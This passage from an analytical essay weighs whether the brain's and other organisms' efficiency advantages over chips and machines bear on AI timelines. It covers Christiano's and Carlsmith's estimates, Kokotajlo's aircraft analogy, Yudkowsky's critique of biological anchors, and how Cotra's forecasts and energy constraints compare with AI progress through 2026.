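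Even with one measure and a fair sample, the factor would change over time. Alexander pointed out that Christiano's scores span five orders of magnitude and "don't even make sense as stable estimates", because solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. Chips have also improved. By Christiano's figures, a Celeron processor in 2000 performed 500 million operations per second on 20 watts, which makes the V100 nearly 7,000 times as efficient. Christiano thought the true improvement was closer to a thousandfold and put the long-run rate at a factor of ten every five years.

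At that rate, engineers would close a hundredfold gap in ten years. A score of "100 times worse" therefore describes a technology at a particular date, and a forecaster who applies it to minds also has to say which stage of development AI has reached. Alexander still found the table somewhat useful because it made the comparison with nature less mysterious to him. In his view, nature's lead is usually finite, often a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster can add that to the error bars. That is a much weaker use of the table than a correction of exactly ten.

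### Whether biology reaches the best possible design

If evolution had reached the physical limit on some task, engineers might match its design but could never surpass it. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argues that evolution has reached this limit with the brain. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* summarises Cannell's claim as follows: the brain is at the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, and this frontier is a fundamental physical one. A design is on the Pareto frontier if no change could improve it in one respect without making it worse in another.

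Photosynthesis became a test case in the argument that followed. One critic held that plants are at least ten times worse than the best human methods at turning sunlight into chemical energy. A defender of biology replied, after half an hour of searching, that the two were about equal if one measures only as far as ATP, the molecule that powers most work inside cells. These claims can both be true, because plants lose more energy when they use ATP to make sugars and tissue. Engineers also lose energy when they make fuel, and Christiano put the efficiency of turning electricity into chemical energy at about 40%. A solar panel that captures 20% of the sunlight would then store 8% of it as fuel, which is still more than crops typically manage.

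Genetic engineering provided another counterexample. A biotech company reported faster-growing poplars after adding genes from pumpkins and green algae. If trees already had the best form of photosynthesis, adding genes from algae should not help them. The defence was that algae and trees may each have reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better. This weakens the original claim considerably, because engineers can make large changes and so are not confined to a local optimum.

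A participant in the online discussion *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* gave the extreme example that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion, and put the shortfall at 11 orders of magnitude. Fusing hydrogen releases about ten million times as much energy per kilogram as burning fat, so the gap is closer to seven orders of magnitude, but evolution has still clearly missed a large improvement. The reply was that fusion may be impossible for a machine the size of a cell, and that the claim of optimality had covered only computation in cells, the eye and the brain.

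In the same discussion, the critic also noted that brains use neither quantum computing nor reversible computing, a way of calculating that avoids the energy loss from erasing information. Both would be very hard to build out of living cells, but engineers don't have to use living cells. A brain could therefore be the best computer that biology can make and still be far from the best computer possible. Cannell's narrower claim, that conventional chips cannot do much better than neurons, could still be true despite all of these examples, because none of them includes a measurement of the brain.

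### The brain and the chip

Christiano compared the energy efficiency of the brain with that of a V100 GPU. The V100 performs about 50 trillion operations per second (50 TFLOP/s) on 300 watts, or 0.17 trillion operations per joule. He estimated that the brain performs 1,000 TFLOP/s on 20 watts, or 50 trillion operations per joule, which would make it 300 times as energy-efficient.

Christiano thought this overstated the gap. The V100 moves more data per operation than a brain-like program would need, and he expected a leaner design to gain almost a factor of ten. It also used 16-bit numbers, when 8-bit numbers would probably suit the brain's operations better, and he counted this as a factor of four. Finally, his estimate for the brain ranged from 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s, and the comparison used the top figure. He reduced the gap by only a factor of ten, to about 30. If the first two corrections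 apply in full, they bring it below ten, and using his low figure for the brain as well eliminates it.

The figure for the brain is the weakest part of the calculation. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated it at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The basic argument for the middle of the range is that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP. Cotra cites 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. The amount of computation each signal represents is also uncertain.

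In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says he gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. He also warns that the science is far from settled.

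The next table repeats Christiano's calculation across Carlsmith's range and adds a more recent chip, Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Nvidia rates it at about 1,000 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic while drawing up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

| Estimate for the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule at 20 W | Compared with the V100 | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | Brain 3 times better | Chip 3 times better |
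| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹² | Brain 30 times better | Brain 3.5 times better |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain 300 times better | Brain 35 times better |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain 30,000 times better | Brain 3,500 times better |

Replacing the V100 with the H100 changes the comparison by a factor of nine, but Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, enough to change whether the brain or the chip is ahead. The H100's figure is a peak that real programs don't reach. At 40% of that peak, the chip would be about level with the lowest estimate for the brain. On the other hand, 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the H100's speed, and 2026 accelerators are more efficient, particularly with low-precision numbers. If the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, brains probably still lead in operations per joule, but by less than Christiano's typical factor of 100 to 1,000.

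Comparing the energy that people and machines use for the same output avoids having to count the brain's operations. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) takes this approach. It re-examines the popular claim that natural intelligence is more efficient, now that language models and people both produce text, and objects to comparing the watts of a brain and an H100 directly. Cotra gives the speed of ordinary conversation as 2.5 words per second, so a speaker's brain, running at 20 watts, uses 8 joules per word. An H100 drawing 700 watts would have to produce about 88 words per second to match this. A single chip serving many users at once can exceed that rate, at least with models of moderate size.

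This calculation leaves out the energy used to train the model and to run the rest of the server, and a person who is talking is also seeing, balancing and remembering. It also treats all words as equally good. Even so, it suggests that machines may already use less energy than brains for some kinds of writing, although the central estimate puts machines behind by a factor of 35 in operations per joule.

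## Whether AI has to match the brain's efficiency

If brains still perform about 35 times as many operations per joule as chips, the gap affects when AI will match human abilities only if AI has to become efficient first. The claim that AI must become efficient before it becomes capable is easily confused with the claims that AI will become as capable as a human brain and that it will become as efficient as one, doing the same work with as little energy or as few operations. Forecasters who use evolution's lead in efficiency to predict when transformative AI will arrive need the claim about order, and the history of flight is mostly evidence against it.

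### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that transformative AI is far away. He thought the same of its complexity and its mysteriousness. The argument has four steps:

1. Evolution produces efficient, complicated designs whether or not a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes.
2. The brain would therefore look much as it does even if a simple artificial network ten times its size could match it.
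3. Since we would find an efficient brain in either case, finding one barely changes the odds that a simple network is enough.
4. Anyone who cites some property of the brain as a reason to expect a long wait must therefore show two things: that transformative AI needs the property, and that engineers won't obtain it soon after they can build and train large enough networks.

The main support for the claim about evolution is that larger brains and longer childhoods would put an animal at a disadvantage. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, hinder movement and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer would give the animal more chances to be eaten before it reproduced, so evolution builds in instincts instead of relying on experience. Evolution already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding clever refinements takes few extra resources.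 A company that can buy more chips and collect more text is under much less pressure of this kind.

The argument removes a reason to expect a long delay, but it isn't evidence that the delay will be short. The brain's efficiency is equally compatible with a world where no simple network of affordable size would work.

Kokotajlo used data efficiency to show that a good objection needs more than a bare comparison between AI and people. People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI system would be severely disabled. But a bird that burned energy like a plane would also be in serious trouble, and planes work fine.

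In a better version of the objection, the objector first argues that data efficiency is necessary. Transformative AI would have to do tasks such as managing corporations and leading armies, and a slow learner would make many damaging mistakes, or its skills would go out of date, before it had enough experience. The objector then argues that data efficiency will take decades to achieve. Researchers have already been trying for decades. Larger networks learn from less data, but on the current trend they would still need more data than people do after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Searching for a better learning method the way evolution did might take far more computation than anyone will have.

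Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its factual claims as plausible illustrations without checking them, and some looked false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines were far off because they needed a bird's energy efficiency or control in the air. Flying machines turned out not to need that efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it looked.

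Language models have since given his reply some support. Someone who heard 2.5 words per second, nonstop, from birth to age 32 would hear about 2.5 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were useful even though they needed several thousand times as much language. The objection is stronger for skills such as running a company for ten years, where nobody can supply trillions of examples.

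### Engine power and the first aeroplane

Kokotajlo also argued for one particular milestone. He imagined an optimist in the late 1800s who believed that the key variable for flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and so would have forecast flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. The corresponding AI optimist thinks the key variables are a network's size and how long it trains, and expects human-level AI within a few years of anyone being able to train a brain-sized network for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

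Kokotajlo started with a hunch about engines. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its power per weight was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The graph of these figures shows power per weight improving over time, with powered flight arriving about when engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concluded that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

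The data have several gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engines' power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo guessed that about half of a locomotive is something other than engine, and he checked that the two best steam engines needed no correction. The line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful. That is reasonable for a trend that covers such a long period, but it leaves the year when engines matched birds rather uncertain.

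The physics of level flight explains why engine power mattered, and also why parity with birds is not a real threshold. The useful power an aircraft needs for each kilogram of its weight is

power per kilogram = g × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

At the Wright Flyer's airspeed of 31 miles per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, an aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 needs 17 watts per kilogram, and one with a ratio of 4 needs 34. An inventor with a worse wing can therefore still fly by using a stronger engine. This is Kokotajlo's point about brute force, that more of the key variable makes the design problem easier. But better design can also make up for a weaker engine, so the engine power needed depends on what designers know. By Kokotajlo's figures, human muscle delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet the Gossamer Albatross flew on pedal power. Its builders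 had better materials and decades of aerodynamics to draw on.

Fuel efficiency doesn't appear in the formula. An engine that wastes nearly all its fuel can still lift an aircraft, although the aircraft won't go far. In AI, the energy a chip uses per operation is similar to fuel efficiency. A wasteful chip raises the electricity bill but can run the same program. The number of operations the program needs is more like the lift-to-drag ratio, since a less efficient program needs more computing power before it works at all.

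Engine power alone did not solve every problem of flight. Kokotajlo described a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to show how simple a design could be with engines a hundred times more powerful. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep such a craft stable, a problem that more power would not have fixed.

Readers of the essay raised two further objections. One was that nuclear fusion also seems to have known key variables, such as temperature and pressure, yet decades of improvement have not produced a commercial power station. The other was that flight may be an easier problem than human-level intelligence, because it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once. Kokotajlo himself called the precedent weak evidence. He wanted a study of other inventions with biological counterparts,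 and thought that flight would become strong evidence for early AI if it turned out to be typical. AI Impacts planned much the same study in 2019 but did not complete it.

### How inefficient the early aircraft were

Kokotajlo cited the AI Impacts flight table to support the claim that planes succeeded without a bird's efficiency. On the published figures, the albatross achieves 23 to 136 times the Wright Flyer's mass-distance per unit of energy, but only 2 to 8 times the 747's. Engineers first flew very inefficient machines and closed most of the gap afterwards. A forecast based on efficiency needs the opposite order, in which efficiency comes first.

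However, the initial gap in efficiency was probably much smaller than it appears in the table. Correcting both scores for wind makes the albatross only about three to five times as efficient as the first aeroplane. A bird that needed five times as much food would still probably starve, so Kokotajlo's point holds. But flight is then a precedent for a machine succeeding when it is about a fifth as efficient as its biological counterpart, and a much weaker precedent for one succeeding when it is a thousandth as efficient.

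The same figures give some support to a view less favourable to AI. In 2011 a commenter in an online debate argued that artificial flight had never greatly outperformed natural flight. A harpy eagle can lift more than three quarters of its body weight, and a cargo version of the 747 takes off at almost twice its empty weight, so the two lift similar loads relative to their own weight. The eagle can also snatch its load from a mountainside or from under water. The 747 and the albatross are about equally efficient in still air, so the commenter was roughly right if performance is measured by such ratios. Engineers might likewise build AI that matches the brain's performance per unit of energy or computation but does not greatly exceed it.

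Efficiency ratios leave out size and speed, though. A 747 carries hundreds of people far faster than an albatross flies, and no number of albatrosses could do the same job. An AI system that only matched the brain's efficiency could still run on ten thousand times the brain's power. The eagle's versatility matters more to the comparison. Aeroplanes transformed travel without being able to land on a branch, but a machine that replaces people in most kinds of work has to cope with unfamiliar situations, so it needs more of a bird's adaptability than any aircraft has.

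### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects both the brain's energy use and its computation as guides to when human-level AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

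Yudkowsky thought Moravec was wrong to assume that a machine would need about the same resources as a brain. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips clearly use electricity in a completely different way from how neurons use food. Yudkowsky argued that chips and neurons use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how minds compute.

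Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He expected the requirement to fall as knowledge grows, and thought it could fall below what the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel many things that a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature.

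Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's forecast, answered the 20-watt comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that he would take an anchor based on power seriously if there were no better measure and if AI improved systematically as it used more power for useful work, showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, and were only now approaching the brain's power use. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions, and that extra power would be useful mainly because it allows more computation. He also expected scientists to come closer to the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using energy.

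Karnofsky also replied that the anchors can be useful even if the first transformative system looks nothing like a brain. Cotra's method estimates when someone could afford to train a very large model by known techniques. If those techniques work at all, somebody will probably use them, or find a cheaper way, by the time such training becomes affordable, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI.

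This reply depends on the known route working. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, and guessed that the design behind OpenAI's GPT-3 language model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design probably would work. So far, events have supported Karnofsky's view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that progress had mostly followed predictable trends in computation, without the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

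### The forecasts and what happened

Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Alexander attributes most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real improvement was closer to threefold. The computing power used for training also grew about 3.6 times a year, so effective computation grew 10.7 times a year. Her model had implied 3.6 times a year for the two combined. John Crox compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI and found that the corrected inputs gave a date of 2030.

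By comparison, the allowance for evolution's superiority had little effect on the forecast. Cotra's tenfold penalty raises the training requirement about a hundredfold. When effective computation grows 3.6 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes three and a half years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes less than two. Refining the penalty by measuring hearts, kidneys and wings would shift the forecast less than an error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress would.

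AI developers have also passed the brain-lifetime milestone, at least in computation, which Cotra puts at about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If training computation grew 3.6 times a year from GPT-3, a 2026 training run would use around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 200 human lifetimes' worth. Kokotajlo's milestone also requires a brain-sized network, but he deliberately left "size" undefined. The largest open models have on the order of 10¹² parameters, while the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so developers have not reached brain size by that count.

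Transformative AI did not appear as soon as training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP, but AI's abilities have grown very quickly since. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a human would need. In January 2026 the best measured model managed about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress.

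The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, made its most dramatic revision in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The methods the group lists extrapolate how much AI speeds up research, how much of the work it automates and how good its research judgement is, and none of them uses the brain's energy efficiency.

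### Where energy still matters

The brain's lead in efficiency has not held up AI development because electricity is cheap. At its peak rate, an H100 chip would use about 200,000 kilowatt-hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, taken here as 32 years. A brain needs about 5,600 kilowatt-hours for the same period. At Christiano's price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the chip's electricity would cost $10,000, or $25,000 if it ran at 40% of its peak rate.

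Energy would have been decisive if AI had needed far more computation. A typical middle estimate from Cotra's report was around 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On H100s at their peak rate, that would take about 7 × 10²⁰ joules, slightly more than the whole world uses in a year. Nobody could have trained such a model without much better chips or algorithms. Poor efficiency can therefore delay capable AI, but the length of the delay depends mainly on the number of operations needed, which we can't estimate by comparing wings or kidneys.

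AI uses little energy on short tasks. Google researchers reported in August 2025 that the median text request to their company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines but not training. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and a person would need longer than that to write many of the answers. Google also reported that the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, so in this case efficiency improved greatly after the product was already in wide use.

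Long tasks use much more energy. An AI worker that kept ten 700-watt chips busy all day would use 168 kilowatt-hours, 350 times as much as a brain. The electricity would cost about $8, far less than a skilled person's daily wage. Renting the chips would cost considerably more than powering them. A company with one such worker would have little reason to care whether it matched the brain's efficiency.

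The case that energy limits AI is much stronger when there are many workers. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That would power about eight million AI workers using ten chips each. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency projects that demand will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and it lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the constraints on growth. A billion such workers would need 7,000 gigawatts, about twice the world's present electricity generation. If each used as little power as a brain, they would need 20 gigawatts, a little over a third of what data centres used in 2025.
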